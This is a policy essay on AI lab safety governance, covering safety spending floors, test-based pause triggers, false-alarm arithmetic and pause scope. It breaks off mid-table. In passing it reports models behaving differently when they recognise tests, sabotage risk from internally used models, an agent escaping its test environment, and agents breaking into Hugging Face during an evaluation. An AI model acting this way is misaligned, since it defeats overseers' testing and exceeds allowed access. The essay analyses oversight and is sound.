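The case for a minimum is also much stronger for some kinds of safety work than for others. A company already has good reasons to stop thieves from copying its model weights or criminals from abusing its chatbot, because it would lose money and customers in either case. It has weaker reasons to fund a general method for detecting whether a model is deceiving its makers, because rivals would benefit just as much.

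### What counts as safety research

A company that spends $10 billion a year on research might spend $0.2 billion of it on alignment research and dangerous-capability evaluations, $0.5 billion on security, $0.8 billion on monitoring for misuse and $1.5 billion on training models to follow instructions. Its safety share would be 2 per cent if only the first category counted, and would rise to 7, 15 and then 30 per cent as each of the others was added.

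| Items counted | Safety spending | Share of research | Extra needed to reach one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and dangerous-capability evaluations | $0.2 billion | 2% | $3.13 billion |
| The above, plus security | $0.7 billion | 7% | $2.63 billion |
| The above, plus misuse monitoring | $1.5 billion | 15% | $1.83 billion |
| The above, plus training to follow instructions | $3.0 billion | 30% | $0.33 billion |

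The last column assumes that total research spending stays at $10 billion. Under the widest definition of safety research, the company could probably reach a third by reclassifying a few projects, but under the narrowest it would have to raise its safety spending almost seventeenfold.

There is a case for counting each of the disputed items. Security protects against the theft of a dangerous model, but much of it is guarding and maintenance that any company with valuable secrets would buy. Misuse monitoring prevents real harm, but its cost tends to rise with the number of customers, so a company could meet the minimum by selling more. Instruction training's safety and commercial purposes are the hardest to separate, because it makes models behave more as people intend and also makes them products that people will pay for. The first row is the best starting point for a minimum on *research*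 spending because it contains most of the work that a company has little private reason to fund. Companies could report the other three items alongside it.

Even under a narrow definition of safety research, companies could raise the percentage they report by shrinking the total research budget. If the company moved $2 billion of unrelated research into a product development budget, its 2 per cent would become 2.5 per cent without any increase in safety spending.

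### Choosing a unit

A floor could use any of four units, and a company could satisfy each of them without doing more safety research.

| Unit | What it measures | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research budget | Money for salaries, chips and grants | Relabel security or product work as safety; shrink the research total by moving projects elsewhere |
| Share of computing power | Chip-hours used for safety work | Label mixed experiments as safety; run capability research on outside chips that nobody counts |
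| Share of staff | People assigned to safety | Change job titles; count part-time work as full-time; hire people and deny them chips |
| Fixed payment into a common fund | Cash that leaves the company | Cut in-house safety work by the same amount; pay in services valued at list price |

A minimum set as a share of budget would cover the most safety work, but outsiders would have to trust the company's internal accounts. Computing power leaves better records. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's description of compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But some safety work needs few chips, so a minimum based on compute would barely count a researcher's month of reading transcripts of a model's behaviour or proving a theorem.

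Staff numbers have become less informative as AI systems do more of the research themselves. They also don't show whether a safety team has the equipment to run its experiments. A fixed payment is the easiest to confirm because one only has to check whether a bank transfer happened, but it matters less as the company grows unless the pledge ties it to revenue or research spending.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), by two researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers the most detailed scheme for measuring how companies use computing power. A company would log every job's chip-hours, owner and purpose, converting hours on different chips into a common unit. AI classifiers and people would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly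 chosen non-capability projects. An outside auditor would verify the result.

Their sorting rule counts any job that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, similarly argue that it is better to misclassify some harmless work as capability research than to let capability research pass as something else. Both rules would exclude nearly all the instruction training in the example above, along with some genuine alignment research.

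The same researchers would rather cap capability research than set a minimum for safety research. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean suggest a cap of 15 per cent of computing power from January 2027. A cap avoids having to define safety research, but it doesn't guarantee that the freed computing power goes to safety. In their illustration of a less strict limit, capability research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of computing power, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Research without significant capability benefits rises only from 4 to 11 per cent.

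### Proposals and pledges with numbers

The best-known proposal comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, who called in 2024 for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Including ethical use makes the category broad, so a company like the one in the example could claim to be close to the target already. If only research on severe risks counted, a company spending around 2 per cent on it would have to reallocate a very large part of its research budget.

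OpenAI made the best-known company pledge in July 2023, when it promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. It set up a Superalignment team to do the work. The pledge did not specify how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant a fifth of the company's 2023 chips running for the team throughout the four years, or a fixed amount of computing spread over that period, which would be far less in any one year. Because the pledge counted only computing power secured "to date", the promised amount would soon be a much smaller share of the company's total as it grew. If a company's computing power doubled every year, 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would be 2.5 per cent of what it had three years later.

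The team lasted less than a year. Both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That month Fortune, citing anonymous people familiar with the matter, reported that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike's statement supports their account. OpenAI could have answered the report by publishing the team's compute allocation.

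After the team ended, an OpenAI document last updated in May 2026 still included a 20 per cent computing claim, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks companies' policies. ConductAtlas found no description in the document of how OpenAI measures or reports the share.

Newer proposals mostly set the minimum as a share of computing power. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project wants minimum shares both for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that companies reach 25 per cent by the time models score 205 on an index of general capability, and go higher after that. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index. The 25 per cent figure is based on nuclear power, where, according to the post, safety makes up 20 to 30 per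 cent of a plant's capital cost. The comparison is loose because reactor builders mostly pay for known protections, while alignment teams are still looking for them. Tying the share to capability is more useful, because it lets a company promise a large share before it has to provide one.

In October 2026 Anthropic made the newest percentage pledge by a leading company, saying it would give at least 5 per cent of its shares to a public-benefit fund (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). *Anthropic Pledges 5% Equity to New Public Benefit Fund* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the plan needed shareholders' approval, and that the fund could receive another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's valuation above a set baseline. The sums could be very large. But the pledge sets no minimum for what Anthropic spends on making its own models safe,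 because the percentage is a share of ownership and public benefit is much wider than safety research.

### What companies disclose

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, while AI-driven research took about 12 per cent. The company discussed reserving resources for safety work as one way to use such measurements, but the estimate did not commit it to keeping the share at 6 per cent or any other level.

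The figure covers one week, relies on Anthropic's own classification and leaves out the computing that serves customers. Gan calculates from the company's accounts that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 per cent of its spending on computing. If all the rest went to research, safety work would have used about 4 per cent of the total. This estimate is rough because it combines a week of chip use with spending over a longer period, but it shows why a pledge has to specify the total on which its percentage is based.

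Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it expects its numbers to change if the industry agrees to slow down. It also plans to have them monitored by embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with continuing, employee-like access. A series of figures would be far more useful than one week's. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which means that managers can move chips away from safety work as easily as towards it.

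Anthropic has been vaguer elsewhere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them. That phrase could describe almost any row of the accounting table.

American accounting rules require companies to report their total spending on research and development, but not how much of it goes to safety. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta can therefore report tens of billions of dollars of research in their securities filings without showing how much of it concerns safety. A safety figure in those filings would probably be more reliable than one published elsewhere, since investors can sue over false statements in them. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which precedes a public sale of shares, on 26 October. In *Anthropic Files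 Its S-1*, a close reading on the thezvi blog, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only with the rest of the industry. This is a critic's interpretation, but it fits the incentives described above, since a company selling shares has a strong reason not to promise sacrifices that its rivals won't make.

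Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that regular, audited reports on computing use should come before any limit on it. The same order makes sense for a minimum for safety spending, because without a baseline nobody can tell whether a promised 10 per cent would double a company's safety work or halve it.

### Objections to a floor

Critics can fairly say that spending is an input and that a company could waste all of it. Gan's model gives an idea of how returns might fall even when the work is good. It assumes that half of what a company learns about safety at the starting share of 5 per cent needs no dedicated computing, for example because staff learn from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If *s* is the share in per cent, the speed of learning relative to the start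 is:

½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5)

Doubling the share to 10 per cent therefore speeds up learning by about a fifth, and quadrupling it to 20 per cent speeds it up by half. Raising it to one-third of all computing power would make learning about 1.8 times as fast but use almost seven times as much computing power.

Even so, the gains in the model are large. Shifting computing from customers to safety research, and concentrating it early, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 per cent in another. Gan took the risk judgments from the AI Futures Project and assumed that safety research is productive, so the results can't show that it is. They do suggest that a minimum could be worthwhile despite steeply diminishing returns.

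In the model, spending early is also better, because knowledge gained at the start protects against all later risks. This weighs somewhat against ptd's plan, in which the share starts at 25 per cent near a capability milestone and then rises, although companies may accept a distant obligation more readily.

The practical reply to the objection about inputs is that a company can promise to fund research and publish the results, including failures, even though nobody can promise a discovery. Amodei's essay points to a limit on this reply. He argues that investment in preventing risk is no longer enough unless capabilities also advance more slowly. More funding can't replace the months a safety team needs to study one model before the company trains the next.

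The second objection is that safety research often improves capabilities. Methods for making models follow human preferences helped turn them into popular products, and a better understanding of how a model works may help engineers make it more capable. A minimum that counted all such work would partly subsidise the race. Excluding everything with a capability benefit, as Dean and Larsen do, solves that problem but discourages research that may be among the most useful for safety. A company could instead report mixed projects separately and count half their cost. This rule is crude, but it limits how much the company gains by relabelling capabilities work as safety research. The overlap also matters for how much a company should promise. Gan finds that committing to a fixed share in advance has little downside in most of the cases tested, except where safety work also advances capabilities.

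A third difficulty is that a floor may fund work that companies would have done anyway. A floor of 5 per cent of research computing would have required nothing new from Anthropic in July 2026. Counting security work towards the floor would make this worse, since companies have to protect their models regardless. To increase research, the floor has to be above a published baseline and count only narrowly defined work. A floor at the current level still has some value because it would prevent cuts when money is short or a rival pulls ahead. The Superalignment team might have benefited from that protection if the 20 per cent commitment had been measurable.

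A pledge that sets only the share of computing for safety research also lets the company choose where the extra computing comes from. If the company takes it from customers, new capabilities arrive on schedule but customers get less service. If it comes from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety researchers more time but also keeps the company at each dangerous stage for longer. In Gan's baseline, halving the share for capability research delays the end of an 18-month period of rapid progress by 4.1 months. Taking computing from customers is the better option if they can use the chips that capability research frees up when that period ends. Otherwise, capability research should contribute too.

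### In-house teams or independent researchers

In-house researchers can study a model while it is still in training, look inside it and use far more computing power than a university could afford. But they work for the company whose product they may find unsafe, and its managers can withhold their chips, delay their papers or dissolve their team. Independent researchers have more freedom to report bad news and can compare several companies' models, but they usually see those models late and from the outside.

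The companies' main joint attempt to fund outside research is the AI Safety Fund, which the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum set up with philanthropic donors in October 2023. It totals a little over $10 million. The forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists two rounds of grants, the first in April 2024. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reported in December 2025 that 11 recipients shared more than $5 million in the second round. They included Apollo Research, which is building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme against their users, and SecureBio, which tests whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. The forum says the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

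The whole fund, over more than two years, amounts to 0.1 per cent of a single year's research budget at the company in the example. Researchers could evidently use more. The second round drew over 100 proposals, and the British government's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for its first 60 grants, worth £27 million (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). Some of the rejected proposals were no doubt weak, but with success rates of around one in ten, a lack of applicants isn't limiting spending.

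The fund's rules and management have also limited its independence. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* restricted awards to research on deployed versions of models, which excluded the unreleased systems that caused trouble in the summer of 2026. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the forum, an industry body of the companies that build the models, took over managing the grants for studying them.

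Other grants avoid some of these problems. When OpenAI gave $2 million in November 2026 for research on AI and children, the research teams kept control of their conclusions and promised to publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). The same terms would suit research on frontier risk well, though the subject is very different. In October, Nvidia addressed the shortage of chips by pledging computing worth $250 million over five years to British safety researchers. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) describes the pledge as capacity rather than grants. It is worth about 25 times as much as the AI Safety Fund, but researchers can't pay salaries with it, and it may cost Nvidia less than the stated value.

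A minimum could require both kinds of research. If six companies the size of the one in the example each paid 1 per cent of their research budgets into a common fund, the fund would receive $600 million a year, about 60 times what the AI Safety Fund has had in total. American electricity companies have pooled research money in a comparable way for decades. The AI companies would need to give up control over which projects get funded and what the researchers publish, and to let grantees test models before release. In-house work would need its own minimum, measured in computing power, so that a company couldn't pay its contribution by taking chips from its own safety team.

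## Choosing the test results that trigger a pause

A promise to stop work on a dangerous model needs a *trigger*, a test result or other finding that counts as reaching a threshold and sets off the promised action. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Experts disagree, however, about what "sufficiently" means. Alaga and Schuett call defining a failed evaluation one of the most difficult parts of their scheme, and they don't attempt it.

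### From a feared harm to a trigger

Biological weapons are a useful example because companies have tested for them longer than for most other dangers. A company must take five steps to get from a general fear to a specific test result.

Choosing the test results that trigger a pause begins with a threat scenario, which specifies who might do what. Anthropic uses two scenarios for chemical and biological weapons. In one, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known type of weapon. In the other, a well-funded team develops a new type.

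The company then identifies what a model could supply that the attackers lack. In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, its September 2026 model, the threshold for the first scenario (CB-1) is significant help with making and using a weapon. The threshold for the second (CB-2) is the ability to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier.

Nobody can test this by building a weapon, so the third step is to find a safe substitute. Anthropic asks specialists to work through scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. It also gives biologists a defensive research problem of comparable difficulty and runs automated tests. These substitutes are imperfect, and Anthropic plans to retire one automated test because the company increasingly doubts that a good score means the resulting design would work.

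The fourth step is to choose a score. Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. These scores didn't trigger anything by themselves. Anthropic combined them with other evidence, concluded that the model "may cross" CB-1, and kept the safeguards it already applied to earlier models on the same cautious assumption. For CB-2, it describes one of its main automated tests as an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient", so even a very high score wouldn't show that a model had crossed that threshold.

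Finally, someone has to decide whether a test result triggers a pause. At Anthropic, the company itself decides. According to its policy page, since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This power doesn't extend to decisions about models. A precise trigger would name the person who decides, preferably someone whose targets don't depend on the release date.

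### Capability, risk, incidents and speed

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do with its safeguards removed. A company can test for this during training, before the model has harmed anyone, and outsiders with access can repeat the test. But the test doesn't measure how well the model is protected, and a very capable model behind strong filters may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can download.

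A trigger based on estimated risk takes safeguards into account, but it requires several guesses. Suppose that ten groups a year would try to make a weapon, that an unprotected model would raise each group's chance of success by one percentage point, and that safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts to use the model. The model would then cause one extra attack every 200 years on average. If the safeguards stop only 80 per cent, it would cause one every 50 years. The estimated risk quadruples with this change in the safeguards' success rate, which the company can't measure well.

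Anthropic moved towards this approach in February 2026. *Section 2*, an outside summary of one of its system cards, describes less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk. The company often rates that risk in words. In August it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". If it promised to pause at "moderate", outsiders would be unsure how close it was to pausing.

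Incidents, including near misses such as an agent leaving its test environment, can also serve as triggers. They require no forecast, and they can expose faults that capability tests would miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted eleven months. Testing the model's knowledge of biology would not have found it, because the fault was in the filters. But an incident can trigger a pause only after somebody notices it, which in this case took most of a year.

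The newest kind of trigger is the speed of AI-led research. Anthropic has a threshold for systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams. One sign it looks for is AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own AI progress. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that this means progress in what models can do, not its researchers' productivity. Staff who write code twice as fast may not double that progress, because they may still have to wait for the same chips.

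*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that legislation include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. A trigger based on the speed of AI progress gives little information about any particular danger, but it is mainly useful as a warning that the other tests are going out of date faster.

These triggers detect different problems, so a company that wants to cover all of them has to promise to pause when any one trigger occurs. If it required two at once, work on a highly capable model could continue until the model had also caused an incident.

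### How far below the danger level

A trigger set exactly at the danger level comes too late, because models improve between tests and tests are inaccurate. If a score rises by *g* points a month, tests take place every *T* months, and the measurement can be wrong by up to *e* points, the gap between the trigger and the danger level must be at least:

*gT* + *e*

With *g* = 4, *T* = 3 and *e* = 5, the gap is 17 points. If the danger level is 80, the trigger is 63. A model that scores 62 passes, though its true level might be 67. It could then gain 12 points in the three months before the next test and reach 79. With a trigger at 70, a model could score 69, have a true level of 74 and reach 86 before the next test.

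Under the formula, a company that tests less often needs a larger gap. Anthropic's original policy required tests every three months. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had missed this deadline by three days, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. Better testing reduces *e*, but in the example the longer interval raises the necessary gap from 17 to 29 points. Doubling the speed of progress instead would have the same effect, and both changes together would raise the gap to 53 points. A company that expects faster progress should therefore test more often.

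A company also needs time to confirm a result and stop the work. If that takes another two months, the model gains eight more points and the gap grows to 25 points.

The formula's inputs are hard to obtain. When experts rated Mythos 5.1's help with chemical weapons on a scale of 0 to 4, two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. An error that large would take up most of the scale. Anthropic's first policy also had a safety margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer" measured by the growth of the model. In 2024 the company admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead, and argued that the risk was minimal while capabilities rose smoothly.

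The calculation works only if scores rise smoothly. A jump of 20 points between tests would exceed a 17-point gap, and a company would have to guess the size of such jumps to allow for them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists sudden changes with scale as one limitation of its misalignment assessment.

### False alarms and missed dangers

A low trigger will stop some safe models. Suppose that 5 per cent of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

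| Result | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 | 32% |
| Cleared | 5 | 855 | 860 | 0.6% |
| All models | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

Although the test is right nine times out of ten, most of the models it flags are safe, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. Adding triggers increases the number of false alarms. With four independent triggers, each with the same error rate as this test, about 34 per cent of safe models would set off at least one.

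Companies can reduce false alarms by retesting the models that fail. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, it will flag about 40 of the 45 dangerous models again but only 9 or 10 of the 95 safe ones. A model that fails both tests is dangerous 81 per cent of the time. But the second test also wrongly clears four or five dangerous models, which nearly doubles the number missed. Companies should retest with a different method, since repeating the first test would probably repeat its errors, and they should stop the work during the retest. A false alarm would then delay the work by some weeks.

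After a flag, the company should have to show that the model is safe, rather than others having to show that it is dangerous. If a company had to stop only when a model was more likely than not to be dangerous, it could continue after every first flag, because only 32 per cent of flagged models are dangerous. It would then go ahead with the 45 dangerous models, out of 50, that the test had flagged. A one-in-three chance of catastrophic harm is far more than anyone would accept from a bridge or a medicine. At those odds, stopping is worthwhile whenever the harm it would prevent is more than about three times the loss caused by the delay.

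Clearance offers less protection as models improve. If 30 per cent of new models were dangerous, a model cleared by the same test would have a 4.5 per cent chance of being dangerous, more than seven times the earlier figure.

A good result can also become less informative because the test is now too easy. Every new model gets close to full marks, so the score no longer distinguishes between them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, notes that this has happened to the company's best task-based tests of AI research.

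Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that such recognition appeared to affect a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic published little about how much this changed the results, or in which direction. The audit covers conduct rather than knowledge of biology. The problem would still be serious for any trigger, because retesting removes random errors but not a consistent bias.

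### How companies have decided close cases

In 2025 the three leading American developers each got results from biological-weapons tests that they couldn't interpret with confidence. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In August Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level, which Google sets below its actual threshold for such weapons. OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability in February 2026.

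In each of these cases the company was unsure whether the threshold had been crossed, treated it as crossed, and released the model. It could do so because the safeguards were ready. The decisions are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if treating a threshold as crossed meant it had to stop.

Anthropic came closer to that in April 2026, when it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally, citing the size of the jump in the model's capabilities. It still gave selected organisations access, so the decision limited the model's release but did not halt development.

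The CB-2 decisions of autumn 2026 were harder, and some of the evidence pointed towards the threshold. In a test of Mythos 5.1, five teams of biologists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the two teams that included plant disease specialists from the three that didn't, which is roughly what one would expect if the model were replacing scarce expertise. Anthropic still placed the model below CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch, but it applied extra restrictions on sensitive biology.

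Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its reasons. No team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new an idea was. However, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. These are rough estimates, but a rise of almost 80 per cent between two releases suggests that the safety margin needs to be large.

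Mowshowitz agreed with the decision and thought it unlikely that such a modest improvement had crossed the line, but he complained that Anthropic had not explained what higher number would have. He also doubted that the method would give advance warning if somebody found a way round the models' remaining weaknesses and their usefulness suddenly jumped. That doubt is reasonable, because Anthropic's case depends on a short list of weaknesses, and finding them in a test today doesn't show how soon they might disappear.

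The decision about the speed of research was closer still. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it "plausible" that the overall speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

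METR then spent 11 weeks examining the question. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, slightly below the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

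Anthropic again found that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz strongly disputed this. He has a point about the measurement, since a difference of a few hundredths means nothing when the plausible range is almost two units wide. Anthropic's second argument, that its models are not close to replacing its researchers, has more support. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, though METR was uncertain and Anthropic had the opportunity to edit METR's summary. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

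### Company discretion or fixed numbers

The argument for discretion is that any test score chosen in advance as a trigger may measure the wrong thing. If Anthropic had promised to pause whenever a model beat the average expert on its multiple-choice virology test, it would have had to pause for Mythos 5.1, which scored 0.58 against the experts' 0.22. Answering questions is much easier than making a weapon, so the pause would have prevented little. Fixed thresholds also encourage companies to train or test models with the threshold in mind. A company with discretion can also pause when no trigger requires it to, a freedom Anthropic expressly kept in April 2026.

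Fixed numbers are valuable because companies make these decisions when they have the most to lose by stopping. By then staff have finished the model, customers are waiting and a rival may be about to launch. A number published a year earlier is harder to reinterpret, and outsiders can check whether the company acted on it. There is some evidence that firm requirements change behaviour. Reviewing the first two and a half years of its policy, Anthropic said the policy had led it to build stronger safeguards against biological and chemical misuse.

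A particular concern is that companies can change how they define their own thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, saying that the new wording better tracked the threat. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the threshold now covers only models that substitute for scarce experts and ignores other ways a model could help. Anthropic applied the revised threshold to both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. The new wording may well be an improvement, but a company that can rewrite a threshold between models has not fully committed to it.

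Much of this conflict disappears if a fixed test result starts a pause automatically and the company can use its own judgment only to pause earlier. To resume after an automatic pause, the company would have to publish evidence that the result was a false alarm, including the outcome of a different test. For biological weapons, the company might test every two months and pause if at least two of five outside experts rate the model's help at 3 or more out of 4. Any change to the trigger's wording would apply only to models whose training began after the company announced the change.

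## What a pause stops and what ends it

A *conditional pause* is a promise to stop a stated activity if a trigger occurs and not resume it until stated conditions are met. Two companies could announce a pause after the same test result but stop different activities. One might withhold a finished model from the public while its staff continue to use it, and the other might stop training altogether.

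### Five activities a company can stop

The narrowest pause stops only public release. It prevents most misuse by keeping the model away from criminals and careless customers. But employees can still use the model, agents can run on the company's own systems, and thieves can steal the weights. Companies often stop only general release and keep supplying the model to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

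A pause on internal use covers some risks that a release pause misses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, describes sabotage as a near-term risk mainly from models widely used at AI companies, because they could interfere with their successors' training and with the evidence about their safety. Restricting internal use also slows research, since AI models do a growing share of it. A company that pauses internal use has to decide whether testing counts as use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a ban on internal use that exempted tests would not have prevented the break-in.

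Stopping further training keeps the model from becoming more capable and prevents accidents during training. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text and other data, and pausing this stage delays the next large model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, often as an agent that can run programs, so pausing this stage prevents more accidents than pausing pretraining. In either case, the company still has the existing version and could start training another model.

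A pause on training any stronger model removes that way out, provided the company defines "stronger", for example by computing power or test scores. But researchers can still improve their methods during the pause and put all the improvements into the next training run at once. The next model might then be a bigger jump in capabilities than it would have been without the pause, and safety margins between tests work badly when there are big jumps.

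The widest pause stops capabilities research. It keeps improvements from accumulating, but it is the most burdensome option and also halts safety work that makes models more capable. Existing models stay in use unless the company restricts them separately. The AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time for an international agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

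Only better security can protect model weights that already exist; a pause cannot, however broad it is. Otherwise, the right scope for a pause depends on what triggered it. If tests show that a model helps novices with pathogens, pausing its release addresses most of the danger. If an agent has escaped its test environment, pausing release would do almost nothing, and the company needs to restrict internal use and reinforcement learning.

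### How long it lasts and who can end it

Outsiders can easily check a pause of fixed length, but the danger may remain when the time runs out. A pause that lasts "until safeguards are adequate" depends more directly on the danger, but a company could declare its safeguards adequate the next day. A pause works better with both a minimum length and a condition for ending it. In a hypothetical case, a company might stop a release for at least 30 days and resume only after outside testers had failed to get past its new filters in 200 hours of trying. With numbers like these, both the company and its critics would know when the pause was over.

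The condition for ending a pause also has to address the danger that triggered it. Better misuse filters are a good reason to resume after a dangerous result on a biology test, but not after an agent has broken out of containment, because filters on customers' requests don't restrict an agent running inside the company.

Every pause needs exceptions, because testers have to run the model to find out what is wrong with it and engineers have to repair the systems around it. The exception for safety work is the easiest to abuse, since a company could describe a lot of reinforcement learning as research into safer behaviour. Logging each use of an exception and setting an expiry date for each one would make such abuse harder.

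At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) make the final decision on whether to continue development or deployment. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would pose the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the company's risk report. Outside reviewers can publish criticism of that report, but they can't block a decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee.

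Anthropic could also end a pause by changing its rules. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and the company promises only to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect. A notice period of, say, 60 days would stop a company from rewriting an exit condition in the week it wanted to resume. Requiring the consent of one person who does not report to the chief executive would also be sensible.

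### The terms in five company frameworks

The table compares the pause terms of five developers. Anthropic's terms come from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. The other developers' terms come from frameworks published in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so later editions may differ.

| Framework | Trigger | Activity stopped | Exit condition | Exception |
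|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | A "highly capable" model, and either a clear lead over all rivals or strong evidence that all comparable rivals have contained catastrophic risk | "Delay AI development and deployment as needed" | With a lead: a strong argument that the risk is contained, or the loss of the lead. Otherwise: matching the rivals' risk reduction | No promise to pause in other situations, though Anthropic may choose to |
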